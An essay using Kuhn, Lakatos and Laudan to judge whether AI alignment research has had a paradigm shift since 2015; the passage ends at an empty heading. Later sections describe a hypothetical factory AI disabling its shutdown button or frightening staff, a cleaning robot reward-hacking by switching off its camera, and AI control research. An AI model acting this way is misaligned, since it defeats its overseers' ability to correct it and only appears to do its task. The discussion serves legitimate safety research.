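# Why AI safety has been slow to find a new paradigm, and how to judge whether a young field has had a paradigm shift

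## What a paradigm is and what AI safety is said to lack

AI safety is research aimed at preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence systems. AI alignment is the part of it that tries to make those systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend. Other parts deal with misuse, tests for dangerous abilities, and laws and company rules. The field's boundaries are unsettled. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the name should cover any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. They find that safety researchers often reserve it for work on catastrophic risks from future systems. The debate over paradigms is mostly about that narrower field, especially alignment.

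Around 2015 the field was very small. Much of its technical writing came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that worked on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what goals, beliefs and decisions are in an idealised agent. Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom argued about what very capable machines might do. Some computer scientists studied how a machine could learn what people value, and others were starting to look for safety problems in ordinary machine learning. Paul Christiano would soon use the name "prosaic AI" for advanced AI built by scaling known methods, without new ideas about intelligence.

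Researchers often call AI safety "pre-paradigmatic", and some complain that no new approach has yet been widely accepted. Both remarks use ideas from Thomas Kuhn (1922–96), an American physicist who became a historian and philosopher of science. The meanings of his terms have shifted considerably in sixty years, and Kuhn himself changed his mind about one that matters here.

### Kuhn's cycle

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn described a cycle that he thought the natural sciences go through. It starts with competing schools, and his best-known example of this stage is the study of electricity.

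In the first half of the eighteenth century, there were almost as many theories of electricity as important experimenters. One group took attraction and the charge produced by rubbing as the basic facts, and treated repulsion as a sort of mechanical bounce. Another treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic. A third started from conduction and thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through some materials. Each group explained its favourite effects and had trouble with the rest. They all did real experiments, and most read one another's work, but they kept going back to fundamentals.

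Followers of the fluid theory thought that if electricity was a fluid, they might be able to bottle it, an idea their rivals had no reason to try. In the early 1740s, at least two investigators independently developed the Leyden jar, a device that stores charge. Benjamin Franklin then explained how the jar worked, and Kuhn thought this was the most effective argument in making Franklin's theory a paradigm for the whole field. The theory was still far from complete, and it never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other.

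Kuhn first defined a paradigm as an achievement that is impressive enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival ways of working, and that leaves them many problems to solve. He used the term "normal science" for solving these problems without questioning the paradigm. Scientists doing this work measure important quantities more exactly, bring theory and observation closer together, and extend the theory to cases it does not yet cover. Coulomb's law of electrical attraction came from normal science. Earlier experimenters had measured electrical forces with ordinary pan balances and found no simple regularity. Coulomb already believed that every particle of electric fluid acts on every other at a distance, so he built special apparatus to measure the force between point charges and found the regularity.

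Kuhn used the word "anomaly" for a result that the paradigm cannot absorb, and he stressed how many anomalies scientists will tolerate. For sixty years Newton's theory predicted only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point in its orbit nearest the earth. Few physicists took this as a reason to change the theory, and in 1750 Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics used to apply it. But sometimes anomalies accumulate, or one of them blocks work that people badly need to do, and researchers lose confidence in the paradigm. In this state, which Kuhn called a crisis, variants of the old theory multiply and researchers stop agreeing on what the paradigm is. Physics was in crisis when Wolfgang Pauli, a few months before Heisenberg's paper on matrix mechanics, told a friend he wished he had been a movie comedian and had never heard of physics.

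A crisis may end when someone solves the problem by normal means, or when researchers set it aside for a later generation. It may also end in a revolution, in which a new paradigm wins acceptance and researchers rebuild the field on different fundamentals. Kuhn insisted that scientists drop a failing paradigm only when they have another to replace it.

### What the word "paradigm" covers

Readers soon noticed that Kuhn used "paradigm" in many senses. The philosopher Margaret Masterman listed the ones she found in his book. Ian Hacking, in his introduction to the 2012 edition, gives her total as twenty-one, while Kuhn put it at twenty-two or more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, Kuhn wrote his 1969 postscript partly to answer her.

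Kuhn decided that most of the variety in his uses of "paradigm" came from loose writing. For example, he had called Newton's laws a paradigm in one place and part of a paradigm in another. He kept two meanings. The wide one covers everything the members of a scientific community share: the formulas they use without dispute, the models they think with, the values by which they judge a theory, and the solved problems they learned from. He renamed this the "disciplinary matrix". The narrow one covers only the solved problems, and he proposed the word "exemplar" for a concrete solved problem that later researchers learn from and copy.

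Kuhn thought exemplars were the newest and least understood part of his book, and he explained them with physics exercises. Students can know Newton's second law, f = ma (force equals mass times acceleration), and still get stuck on the problems at the end of the chapter. For a falling body, the law becomes mg = m(d²s/dt²), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, s the distance fallen and t the time. For a simple pendulum of length l, hanging at an angle θ from the vertical, it becomes mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²). Students who know f = ma still have to identify the relevant forces and accelerations in each case, and they learn to do this by solving problems until a new situation looks like one they have seen before.

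Researchers do the same on a larger scale. Huygens worked out the swing of a solid pendulum by imagining it as a set of Galileo's idealised point pendulums, bound together and then released. Daniel Bernoulli later found the speed of water leaving a tank by treating the flow like Huygens's pendulum.

This is why one good result can help unite a divided field. Schools that could never have reached common principles through argument may still agree that someone has solved a problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an exemplar suggests new puzzles and ways to approach them, and sets the standard for judging solutions. It also incorporates methods, instruments and bits of theory, so people who accept the solution come to accept those too.

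In 1962 Kuhn had written as though a young field has no paradigm and then acquires one. He also revised this view in the 1969 postscript, where he held that every scientific community has a paradigm in the wide sense, including the quarrelling schools of the early period. When a field matures, he now thought, it gains a different sort of paradigm, one that picks out challenging puzzles, gives clues to their solution and ensures that a clever enough researcher will succeed. Hacking reports that in a later essay Kuhn considered his old way of dividing early science from mature science the most damaging consequence of his use of the word "paradigm". Hacking leaves readers to decide whether Kuhn's revisions are an improvement.

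The inventor of the term "pre-paradigmatic" came to regret it in its literal sense of "before any paradigm". The term is still useful if it means that a field's schools do not yet share problems, methods and standards of success. Some introductions to AI safety call the field pre-paradigmatic and then list its paradigms. This is consistent under the second meaning, because each school can have its own paradigm without the whole field sharing one.

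Kuhn also corrected himself in the postscript by saying that a paradigm belongs first to a group of practitioners and only through them to a subject. The group may be as small as a hundred people, and a revolution may matter to fewer than twenty-five. Anyone looking for a paradigm therefore has to find the group first. On the broad definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer, a decision theorist, an engineer who trains language models and an auditor of biased software may all work on AI safety. They are unlikely to have learned their trades from the same solved problems. A shared paradigm is more plausible in alignment, though it too may contain several communities.

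### The complaint, taken apart

*Pre-paradigmatic*, a short definition from the agent-foundations research group Dovetail, says that alignment lacks an agreed set of concepts, theories and methods, although people do agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems that need a paradigm. Other writers deny that researchers share even a description of the problem. The milder claim is enough to make a field pre-paradigmatic, since researchers who studied electricity before Franklin also had no paradigm, even though they roughly agreed on what they were studying.

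Another complaint is that few new research agendas have appeared since. In autumn 2022 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, was debating people who thought the number of alignment groups and agendas was growing rapidly. He agreed that there were new groups but wrote that there were "basically no new agendas". He judged nearly all the agendas on a list offered by one of them to be at least five years old, even if some had changed form. His example was work on eliciting latent knowledge, which tries to get a model to report what it knows. He saw it as a new take on scalable oversight, an older search for ways to judge AI work that people cannot reliably check unaided.

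He thought most of the new work either took on near-term problems in the hope of learning about long-term ones or tried to make models more transparent. He saw good arguments for such work but was not very optimistic that it would help with existential risk. This was one well-placed person's reading of one list, and the count depends on what is considered new. Someone who classifies eliciting latent knowledge separately will get a different number. The assessment is also four years old, but it is still about the plainest statement of the complaint anyone has made.

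The complaint contains three claims: alignment had no paradigm in 2015, it has not gained one since, and progress toward one has been slower than it should be. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the next.

The claim about 2015 is the easiest to accept. Agent-foundations researchers had a paradigm in Kuhn's later, wider sense, because they had common problems and methods, but most people who came to safety from machine learning did not share it. People disagree about whether the field has gained a paradigm since, and the answer depends a good deal on which tests they apply. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, has spoken of a "partial paradigm shift".

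To call the field slow, one needs some idea of how fast it should have moved. Kuhn offers little guidance on that, and what he does offer is reason for caution. He called the road to a firm consensus "extraordinarily arduous". No single view of the nature of light won general acceptance between remote antiquity and the end of the seventeenth century. When he wrote, the study of heredity had only recently found its first paradigms, and he left open whether parts of social science had any. Ten years without agreement is therefore not, by itself, a sign that something is wrong with alignment, though this history doesn't prove that the field is on schedule. Those who blame the slow progress on how the field selects its people, as John Wentworth does, assume that faster progress was possible.

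### No first paradigm, or no replacement

Writers on alignment also tend to conflate two complaints that Kuhn would have distinguished. "We need a new paradigm" can mean that the field has never had a paradigm, or that it has one (or something close to it) that nothing has replaced.

The claim that AI safety has no first paradigm requires different evidence from the claim that its existing paradigm needs replacing. Someone who makes the first claim should be able to point to schools that do not accept one another's problems or solutions. The field would then need an achievement good enough to draw people out of those schools, but no crisis has to come first. Someone who makes the second claim has to name the ruling paradigm, show where it is failing, and offer a rival, because on Kuhn's account people do not abandon a paradigm because of its failures alone.

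Habryka's remark shows how easily the two get mixed up. It does not establish that alignment lacks a paradigm, because Kuhn observed that scientists seldom invent alternatives while their paradigm is working, and do so mainly before the first one or when something has gone wrong. A field that gains new groups but not new agendas could be settling into normal science, or it could be stuck, with each newcomer joining one of the old schools. Knowing whether the groups treat one another's results as solutions they can build on would help more than counting agendas, which cannot distinguish the two cases. Habryka leaned towards thinking the field was stuck. He wrote in the same exchange that most people who start in it seemed to him quite confused about what problem they were supposed to solve.

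It is easy to confuse a field in crisis with one that has not yet had a paradigm. Kuhn noted that research during a crisis looks very much like research before a first paradigm, except that the area of disagreement is smaller and better defined. In both, researchers make rival proposals and argue about foundations. People also now use "paradigm shift" both for the replacement of one paradigm by another and for a young field's first general adoption of one.

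But the difference changes what a critic is asking for. A critic may believe that alignment researchers have gathered around reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs, and its descendants, and that these methods will fail on systems more capable than the people who judge them. That critic thinks the field has found a paradigm since 2015, but the wrong one.

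## How to judge whether a young field has had a paradigm shift

Two people may look at the same alignment papers and research groups and disagree about whether the field has adopted the wrong paradigm or none at all. To settle this, they would first have to agree on what an adopted paradigm looks like. Kuhn never listed the signs, so the five tests below combine remarks from different parts of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. He might have objected to using them as a checklist.

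1. The approach solved a problem that its rivals already thought important.
2. It supplied an exemplar that other researchers copy.
3. It changed what researchers count as a good question or a good answer.
4. It drew people from rival schools as well as newcomers.
5. It keeps producing puzzles, and researchers keep solving them.

### What Kuhn's book supports

Kuhn's book supports the test about recognised problems. In the chapters that open with *The Route to Normal Science*, he wrote that paradigms gain their status by solving a few problems that practitioners have come to see as acute, and doing so better than their competitors. In the last chapter, he wrote that scientists seldom take up a new candidate unless it seems to resolve "some outstanding and generally recognized problem" that nothing else can. They also want it to keep a good part of what its predecessor could do. A school that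 solves a problem it posed itself gives outsiders no reason to join.

Purely theoretical work could also pass this test. A commenter on *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?*, a short forum post about alignment research, granted that the problem may occasionally be a confusion that everyone shares rather than a practical problem. The commenter's example was the Church–Turing thesis, which equates what a person can calculate by following fixed rules with what a simple abstract machine can compute.

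Kuhn denied that anyone could settle contests between paradigms by counting solved problems. Rival schools disagree about what a theory has to explain, and each can point to something that only its own theory explains. Until chemists discovered the composition of water, the burning of hydrogen was a strong argument against Lavoisier's oxygen theory and for phlogiston, the substance that earlier chemists believed escaped from burning bodies. Kuhn thought the sciences would have had very few major revolutions if scientists had judged every new paradigm only by how well it solved problems compared with its rivals. The test for a paradigm shift therefore requires at least one success that rivals acknowledge, and the total number of successes matters much less.

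The exemplar test rests mainly on Kuhn's 1969 postscript, but his earlier comparison with the law makes it easier to apply. He wrote that a paradigm is like an accepted judicial decision in the common law, which later judges make more specific as they meet new or stricter conditions. Better evidence that researchers are copying a method would therefore be someone who took it to a case its inventor never considered, got stuck where the original gave no guidance, and worked out how to extend it. Praise and citations are weak evidence.

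Another sign of a shared paradigm is that beginners all solve the same problems. All physicists start with examples like the inclined plane and the conical pendulum. Specialists in solids and field theory both go on to use Schrödinger's equation, but they share only its more elementary applications. If trainees in two branches of a young field never work through the same problem, the field probably contains two communities.

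Kuhn illustrated changes in questions and answers mostly through Newton. Many seventeenth-century natural philosophers wanted to explain everything by the size, shape, position and motion of particles that act only by contact. Molière made fun of a doctor who explained the effect of opium by its "dormitive potency". Newton's gravity, if it was an innate attraction between particles, looked like the same sort of empty answer, so many people rejected his theory. Others looked for a mechanical cause of gravity and failed to find one. But scientists could not do without Newton's *Principia*, so they gradually stopped demanding a mechanical cause. By the 1740s, students of electricity could speak of the attractive "virtue" of the electric fluid without being ridiculed.

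Such changes are not always improvements. Phlogiston theorists could explain why metals are so much alike. Chemists lost that explanation when they adopted Lavoisier's theory, and for much of the nineteenth century they did not fault a theory for failing to explain the qualities of compounds. To apply this test to a young field, one would look for questions that good researchers have stopped asking, or for arguments that reviewers now accept but would once have rejected.

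The test about rival schools needs more care because Kuhn described their defeat in two ways. He called a paradigm's victory an increasing shift in the distribution of professional allegiances, which suggests people changing sides. But he also quoted the physicist Max Planck, who wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. In *The Route to Normal Science*, Kuhn wrote that the older schools fade once a synthesis attracts most of the next generation, with some of their members converting and the profession ignoring the rest. Franklin reported that Nollet, the most influential electrical researcher in continental Europe, lived to see himself the last of his sect, apart from one pupil.

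How much newcomers count as evidence of a paradigm shift depends on whether the field is growing. In a field of steady size, students who join the new school are students the old schools failed to recruit. In a fast-growing field, that inference is unreliable. For example, if a field has two schools of fifty people each, and four hundred newcomers all join one of them, that school will have 450 of the 500 researchers, or 90 per cent, without having persuaded a single opponent. AI safety has grown a great deal from a very small base, so a handful of established researchers changing their minds would be better evidence of a shift than any headcount.

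The history of electricity shows what to look for when applying the test about puzzles. In the half-century after 1740, researchers found few new kinds of electrical phenomena, but they built far more sensitive charge detectors, developed the first reliable techniques for measuring charge, and made the study of electrostatic force quantitative. Someone who counted only surprising new effects would have thought the field was stagnating during its most productive period.

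This test has a weakness in a field with an urgent practical aim. Kuhn observed that scientists can focus on problems they have good reason to think they can solve, while engineers and many doctors have to take on problems because they need solving. Safety researchers are in something like the doctors' position. A long run of solved puzzles could mean that they had found a productive paradigm, or that they were streetlighting (working on problems because they are tractable rather than because they matter most).

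Franklin's theory passes all five tests, but this is weak evidence that the tests are sound, because Kuhn based a good part of his account on Franklin. Copernicus is a harder case, and two other philosophers proposed standards that lead to different verdicts on him.

### Lakatos, Laudan and the case of Copernicus

Even a field that passed all of Kuhn's tests might have moved in the wrong direction. Imre Lakatos (1922–74), a Hungarian-born philosopher who worked in London, wanted a standard for judging when one scientific approach deserved to replace another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he developed one by radically revising Karl Popper's criterion for telling science from non-science.

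Lakatos distinguished progressive research programmes from degenerating ones. PhilPapers' *research programs* describes a programme as a series of theories that share a "hard core", which researchers do not modify, and a "protective belt" of further assumptions, which they adjust when an observation contradicts the theory. In a progressive programme, each adjustment leads to a prediction of some fact that nobody expected, and at least some of these predictions turn out to be right. In a degenerating programme, the adjustments only explain away failures. *Science as Successful Prediction*, a set of notes on Lakatos's views, gives a strict version of the rule, that a theory is acceptable only if it leads to the discovery of novel facts.

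Two episodes in nineteenth-century astronomy show the difference. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where he had told them to look. He later proposed another unseen planet to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. Both adjustments protected the hard core of Newton's theory, but only the first led to a discovery.

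The American philosopher Larry Laudan thought that science aims to solve problems, and in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) he proposed judging what he called research traditions by how well they do this. A tradition's record improves with the empirical problems it has solved, weighted by importance, and worsens with its anomalies and conceptual difficulties, such as a conflict with other well-supported beliefs. Laudan also distinguished accepting a tradition from pursuing it, two decisions that Kuhn and Lakatos tended to treat as one. He thought scientists should accept the tradition with the best overall record, but may reasonably pursue one with a worse record if it is solving problems faster.

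These accounts come apart over Copernicus, who published his sun-centred astronomy in 1543. Consider an astronomer who had to take sides in 1600.

By Kuhn's tests, Copernicus's theory did not immediately bring about a paradigm shift. Copernicus claimed to have solved the old problem of the length of the calendar year, but his theory was no more accurate than Ptolemy's earth-centred one and did not directly improve the calendar. It won few converts for almost a century after his death. Its early supporters had little reason to prefer it except a feeling that it was neater, and Kuhn mentions that sun worship helped make Kepler a Copernican. Many astronomers accepted the theory only in the seventeenth century, after Kepler's Rudolphine Tables gave planetary positions far more accurately than any tables based on Ptolemy.

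Lakatos and Elie Zahar argued in *Why did Copernicus's research programme supersede Ptolemy's?*, first given as a talk in 1973, that the Copernican programme was already the better one. Copernicus's theory implied that Venus should show phases like the moon's, but nobody could see them until the telescope arrived, more than sixty years after he died. Zahar therefore widened the definition of a novel fact. According to *Lakatos, Parameter Determination*, this change let a programme also show progress by explaining "atemporal" novel facts, which people may have known for centuries, provided that nobody designed the theory to fit them.

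The backward motion of the planets is an example. Seen from the earth, a planet sometimes seems to stop among the stars and reverse direction. Ptolemy reproduced this by giving each planet an extra circle of suitable size and speed. Copernicus needed no extra circles for this, because in his system the earth overtakes the outer planets and the inner planets overtake the earth, and each time the planet appears to reverse. By Zahar's standard, an astronomer in 1600 already had good reason to be a Copernican.

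Laudan's rule gives a third answer. In 1600 the older tradition still had the better overall record, partly because Copernicus had destroyed the accepted explanation of motion on earth without supplying another. The Copernicans had not been solving problems very quickly, so there was little reason to join them because their work looked promising. That changed in about 1610, when Kepler's work on the orbit of Mars and Galileo's discoveries with the telescope appeared within a year of each other. After that, a follower of Laudan could have pursued the new astronomy without yet accepting it. Laudan said something similar about Galileo's physics, which he thought earned attention by quickly solving a few problems that troubled its rivals.

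Lakatos and Zahar's verdict is the easiest of these to attack. In the 1580s the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe proposed that the planets go round the sun while the sun goes round a stationary earth. As Kuhn notes, this arrangement is geometrically equivalent to Copernicus's, so it explains the backward motions equally well. Copernicus's theory therefore had an advantage over Ptolemy's but not over Brahe's, which also kept the earth at the centre. Lakatos and Zahar's defenders can reply that Brahe was responding to Copernicus and borrowed his best idea. Crupi (2023) wants to revive their argument but concedes that the original attempt was "quite unsuccessful". He also says that sustained opposition to the view that early Copernicans were merely lucky is relatively rare.

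The disagreement is useful because people make all three kinds of claim about alignment without distinguishing them. Someone who announces a paradigm shift may mean that researchers have switched approaches, that an approach predicted something nobody had built into it, or that an approach is improving quickly. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. For example, a method can spread through a whole field because it is convenient, yet predict nothing new about the systems that worry people most.

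### Whether an approach leads to a better one

Laudan distinguishes accepting an approach from pursuing it, which leaves room for approaches that are promising but unfinished. *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* goes further and proposes judging a cluster of safety research by whether it is likely to open lines of work that lead to better paradigms. An approach could then deserve support even if everyone expected to abandon it.

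The idea came from a conversation with John Wentworth, who works on natural abstraction, the hypothesis that very different minds and machines will tend to settle on the same high-level concepts to describe the world. According to the post, Wentworth said that alignment has no good paradigm at present. He did not claim that natural abstraction was one, but he thought it was likely to produce something closer to the right paradigm. When the writer asked how many paradigms away the right one was, Wentworth answered, "Like, I dunno, maybe 3?"

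The post's account is from memory, some months after the event, and the answer was plainly a guess. The writer was even less sure about a second anecdote, in which Wentworth argued online with Ryan Greenblatt, who researches AI control, meaning ways to get useful work safely out of AI systems that might be trying to cause harm. As the writer recalled it, Greenblatt thought control was making progress on a plan that would help if people soon had to align superintelligent systems. Wentworth thought it addressed a tractable part of the problem and was unlikely to lead to anything new. The writer could not find the thread and warned that both the names and the substance might be wrong. Greenblatt replied that he did not remember the exchange but that it sounded plausible.

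He did correct the description of his view, saying that control could help a lot in getting a huge amount of useful work out of AIs, and that this work might then help with aligning superintelligent ones, though that was not clearly the main target at first. His correction complicates the test. Wentworth's objection, as the post reports it, concerned control's ideas, but if AI systems do much of the later research, control might contribute to a better paradigm by supplying labour, even if none of those ideas survived.

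Kuhn's history gives some support to judging approaches by the later work they lead to. The belief that particles act only by contact was a poor guide to gravity, but it led to remarkably good work. It made collisions an important subject for the first time. Descartes posed the problem, Huygens, Wren and Wallis carried it further, and Newton built their results into his laws of motion. His theory of gravity then contradicted the belief that had started the work. Once people had accepted forces that act at a distance, they could make sense of electrical induction, which was the key to Franklin's analysis of the Leyden jar.

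But nobody in Descartes's time could have known this. The post expresses doubt that people can answer its question accurately. The question is also easy to abuse, because anyone can defend an approach that has achieved nothing by calling it the ancestor of something better. Another comment under the post offers a version that researchers could check sooner. They can ask whether a line of work is valuable only if its assumptions are basically right, or whether much of its value would come from finding out where those assumptions are wrong.

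Kuhn made a similar point when he quoted Francis Bacon's remark that "Truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion." If a theory is exact enough to fail in a particular place, researchers have somewhere to look next. On this reading, the successor test favours agendas whose supporters can describe a result that would surprise them. It counts against theories too vague to be wrong and experiments that could only show that a method works.

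### What citations can show

Most of these tests call for judgment, but changes in citations can be counted. In 1962 Kuhn wrote that he thought a revolution should change which older publications researchers cite in their footnotes, and that historians ought to study such changes as a possible index of revolutions. In the postscript he also proposed using citation links, conference attendance and the circulation of drafts to identify the members of a scientific community.

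The best-known modern measure in this spirit is the disruption index, or CD index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced in 2017 for studying patents. It measures whether later work cites a publication instead of the older work it was based on, or along with it. For a single paper, the formula is

CD = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

Here nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, nⱼ is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and nₖ is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. The index runs from −1 to 1. A score near 1 means that later researchers cite the paper but rarely the work it built on. A score near −1 means that almost everyone who cites the paper also cites its references, which suggests that it consolidated an existing line of work.

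In an invented example, a paper cites ten earlier ones. Over the next five years, 60 papers cite it but none of its references, 20 cite it and at least one of its references, and 120 cite its references but not the paper itself. The index is (60 − 20) / (60 + 20 + 120) = 40/200 = 0.2. The paper has displaced its predecessors for some readers, but a larger group still cites the predecessors without it.

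Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023) applied the index to about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*, counting citations in the five years after publication. In every broad field of science, the average score for papers fell by more than 90 per cent between 1945 and 2010. If that result is right, a lack of new paradigms in alignment might have little to do with alignment itself, because all of science would be producing fewer breaks with the past.

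Holst and colleagues (2024) argued in *Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that the decline was largely an error in the data. They focused on database entries that list no references. If the database had lost the ten references of the invented paper above, it could not count any later paper as citing them. All 80 papers that cite the invented paper would fall under nᵢ, the other two counts would be zero, and the score would rise from 0.2 to 80/80 = 1, the maximum.

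Holst and colleagues found that entries of this kind make up a shrinking share of the data, which pulls the average down. Most of the original documents did contain references, but the database had failed to record them. They also found that randomly shuffled citations reproduced the decline as long as the faulty entries stayed in. Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a significant decline remains after excluding these entries, and that their critics had used poorer data. The size of the decline is still in dispute, so it would be unwise to explain the state of alignment by a general slowdown in science.

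Alignment is an especially bad subject for the index, even with clean data, partly because much of the field's experimental work was published in the last five years and so, as of October 2026, lacks a complete five-year record. Older papers have complete records, but five years may be too short. A similar count for Copernicus in 1548, five years after his book was published, would have found very little, and so would one in 1600.

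The other reason is that much of the field's early theory and later argument appeared as forum posts, which the main citation databases mostly leave out. A post that researchers discussed for years may have no score. The gap also distorts the scores of ordinary papers. Suppose most of the ten references in the invented example were forum posts. Of the 20 papers that cite both the paper and its sources, 15 cite none of the sources except the posts, so they move into nᵢ. Of the 120 papers that cite only its sources, 100 cite only the posts, so they drop out of the calculation. The index rises from 0.2 to (75 − 5) / (75 + 5 + 20) = 0.7, which makes a mildly disruptive paper look highly disruptive even though the research is the same.

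In this example, the missing posts make a paper that drew on forum discussion look more original than it was. This bias could affect the comparison people want to make between an early period of online theory and a later one of conference papers. Even if the record were complete, a high score would be ambiguous, because a convenient dataset can displace older ones without changing what researchers consider a good question.

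Kuhn's original suggestion may be more useful here than the modern index. One could read what researchers who belonged to a particular school in 2015 have written since, including their posts, and see whether they now rely on different sources. This would be slow and the sample would be small, but it would give direct evidence about whether anyone changed sides, which citation totals and disruption scores cannot establish.

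### Hindsight and measurement

A sceptic could object that all this is premature, because people recognise paradigm shifts only afterwards. Kuhn partly supports this objection. He thought that, without hindsight, it is hard to find a clearer sign that a field has become a science than a paradigm able to guide the whole group's research. Even with two centuries of hindsight, he could say only that students of electricity reached this point some time between 1740 and 1780. Many of the arguments that now seem decisive also came after the debate was over. Foucault used a pendulum to demonstrate the earth's rotation in the nineteenth century, long after astronomers were convinced of it.

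But some communities noticed the change while it was happening. Most of Lavoisier's contemporaries concluded within a decade that his theory fitted the facts better than its rival, though Joseph Priestley never accepted it. In optics, the wave theory won over its French opponents quite suddenly. Poisson, at first an opponent, had shown that Fresnel's version of the theory implied a seemingly absurd result, a bright spot at the centre of a circular disc's shadow. Fresnel then demonstrated that the spot was there. An observer who applied the tests about recognised problems and rival schools could perhaps have seen within a few years that something important had happened.

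Hindsight also introduces errors. Kuhn devoted a chapter to how textbooks hide revolutions by presenting earlier scientists as if they had worked on today's problems. Scientists can misdescribe their own field's past in the same way. Dalton left three incompatible accounts of how he came to his atomic theory, and all of them suggest an early interest in chemical problems that seem to have occurred to him only along with their solutions. Newton credited Galileo with answering a question that, according to Kuhn, Galileo could not have asked within his paradigms. Researchers looking back on alignment in 2015 may likewise describe early work as a step towards what they do today. Papers, posts and funding decisions from the time are therefore better evidence than later recollections.

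Some of these tests take longer to apply than others. We can already check whether rivals had named a problem before someone solved it, and whether established researchers changed what they work on. Seeing whether an approach will keep producing puzzles takes longer, and the question about successors may take decades to answer. A claim that alignment has had a paradigm shift since 2015 can therefore be well supported on some points and remain open on others.

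Another complaint is that Kuhn's scheme has never had much empirical support. He relied on examples from the physical sciences, many of which he chose because they were familiar, and he called his own survey of how scientists persuade one another "very partial and impressionistic". It is also unclear what would count as a success for the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* reports disagreement over whether any revolution in the strict Kuhnian sense has happened, and over what exactly would count as one.

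Kuhn held that astronomy was in crisis before Copernicus, while Lakatos and Zahar asked how many scholars of the time had noticed a crisis. If historians cannot agree on whether one of the most closely studied episodes in science began with a crisis, nobody should expect to detect one reliably in a field of a few hundred or a few thousand people. To defend Kuhn convincingly, researchers would need to define "paradigm" and "normal science" so that independent readers could recognise them, and then check his pattern against the many fields that have grown up since the 1960s.

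This objection is strong against anyone who uses Kuhn to predict what alignment must go through next. Without that kind of evidence, there is no good reason to think a crisis must come or a single school must win. The objection is weaker against the five tests, because they don't depend on Kuhn's cycle. Someone could reject everything Kuhn wrote about crises and still want to know whether researchers in different groups learn from the same solved problems.

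Parts of the tests could be made fairly exact. A historian could give two readers the same set of papers, ask each to mark the ones that extend an earlier method to a new case, and measure how often they agree. The historian could do the same with a list of problems that different schools called important in 2015, asking the readers to mark which ones each school now accepts as solved. Kuhn wrote in the postscript that a notable achievement greatly reduces the number of competing schools, "ordinarily to one", but he gave no threshold for how many researchers have to change sides before the field has changed. For a field that has gone part of the way, saying which tests it passes is more informative than a yes or no.

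## From mathematical theory to experiments on trained models

In 2015, many full-time alignment researchers wrote mathematics about idealised agents. Most of their successors train language models and run experiments on them. This change is the best candidate for a paradigm shift in alignment since 2015.

### Agent foundations and the shutdown button

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) believed that nobody understood intelligent agents well enough to make a very capable one safe. Nate Soares, who became MIRI's director in 2015, said they asked what they still couldn't solve if the challenge were far simpler. They therefore ignored practical difficulties, for example by giving an imaginary agent unlimited computing power, and studied the questions that still confused them, such as how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself and how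 it can trust a successor more intelligent than it is.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) poses one of the easiest of these problems to state. Suppose a machine runs a factory, and its utility (the number it is designed to maximize) is the number of units it produces. Its expected output is 100 units if it is left running. Its designers add a shutdown button and give the machine a utility of 1 for switching itself off when someone presses the button.

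If the chance of a press is one half, the machine's expected utility is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1 = 50.5. Disconnecting the button would reduce its output by one unit but leave it with 99, so it does that. The designers could raise the reward for switching off to 1,000. Then the machine would do better if someone pressed the button, and it might frighten the staff into pressing it.

One proposed solution adds a correction, θ, to the machine's utility whenever someone presses the button. In simplified form,

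θ = E(U_N | no press) − E(U_S | press)

where U_N is the utility from normal work, U_S is the utility from shutting down, and E means the expected value. In the factory θ is 100 − 1 = 99, so the machine expects 100 whether or not anyone presses the button, and it gains nothing by interfering. Unfortunately, it gains nothing by looking after the button either. If a wire comes loose and the repair costs one unit, the machine leaves it loose. It also has no reason to build the same shutdown behaviour into other machines it makes. Soares and colleagues could not find a utility function that met all their requirements, and they left the problem open.

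Researchers make progress on such a question by finding a proof or a counterexample, without having to train a model. MIRI's researchers did not promise that their formulas would ever appear in a working system. In *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history of alignment research, Richard Ngo points to a 2018 dialogue by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a fictional spokesperson repeatedly warns against drawing direct links from the research to its applications.

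### The argument for studying ordinary machine learning

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues (2016) started from existing technology. They imagined a cleaning robot and asked what could go wrong. It might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer. If it were rewarded for seeing no mess, it might switch off its camera, which they called reward hacking. It couldn't ask its owner about every object before throwing it away. It might put a wet mop in an electrical socket while experimenting with ways to mop, and habits that were safe in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor. Researchers could study versions of all five problems in systems they already had.

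Later that year Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, argued that alignment research should focus mainly on "prosaic AI". He thought people might well build very capable AI by scaling up known methods. If so, it could arrive fairly soon and leave little time to prepare, but researchers would already know roughly what they had to align. He also thought it would be useful to show convincingly that they could not align it, because developers would then have a reason to cooperate on restraint.

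Christiano disagreed with two groups. One thought no one could do meaningful work without knowing more about what powerful AI would look like. The other, which included some people at MIRI, thought that aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible and that safety required a much deeper understanding of intelligence.

### Learning from human judgments

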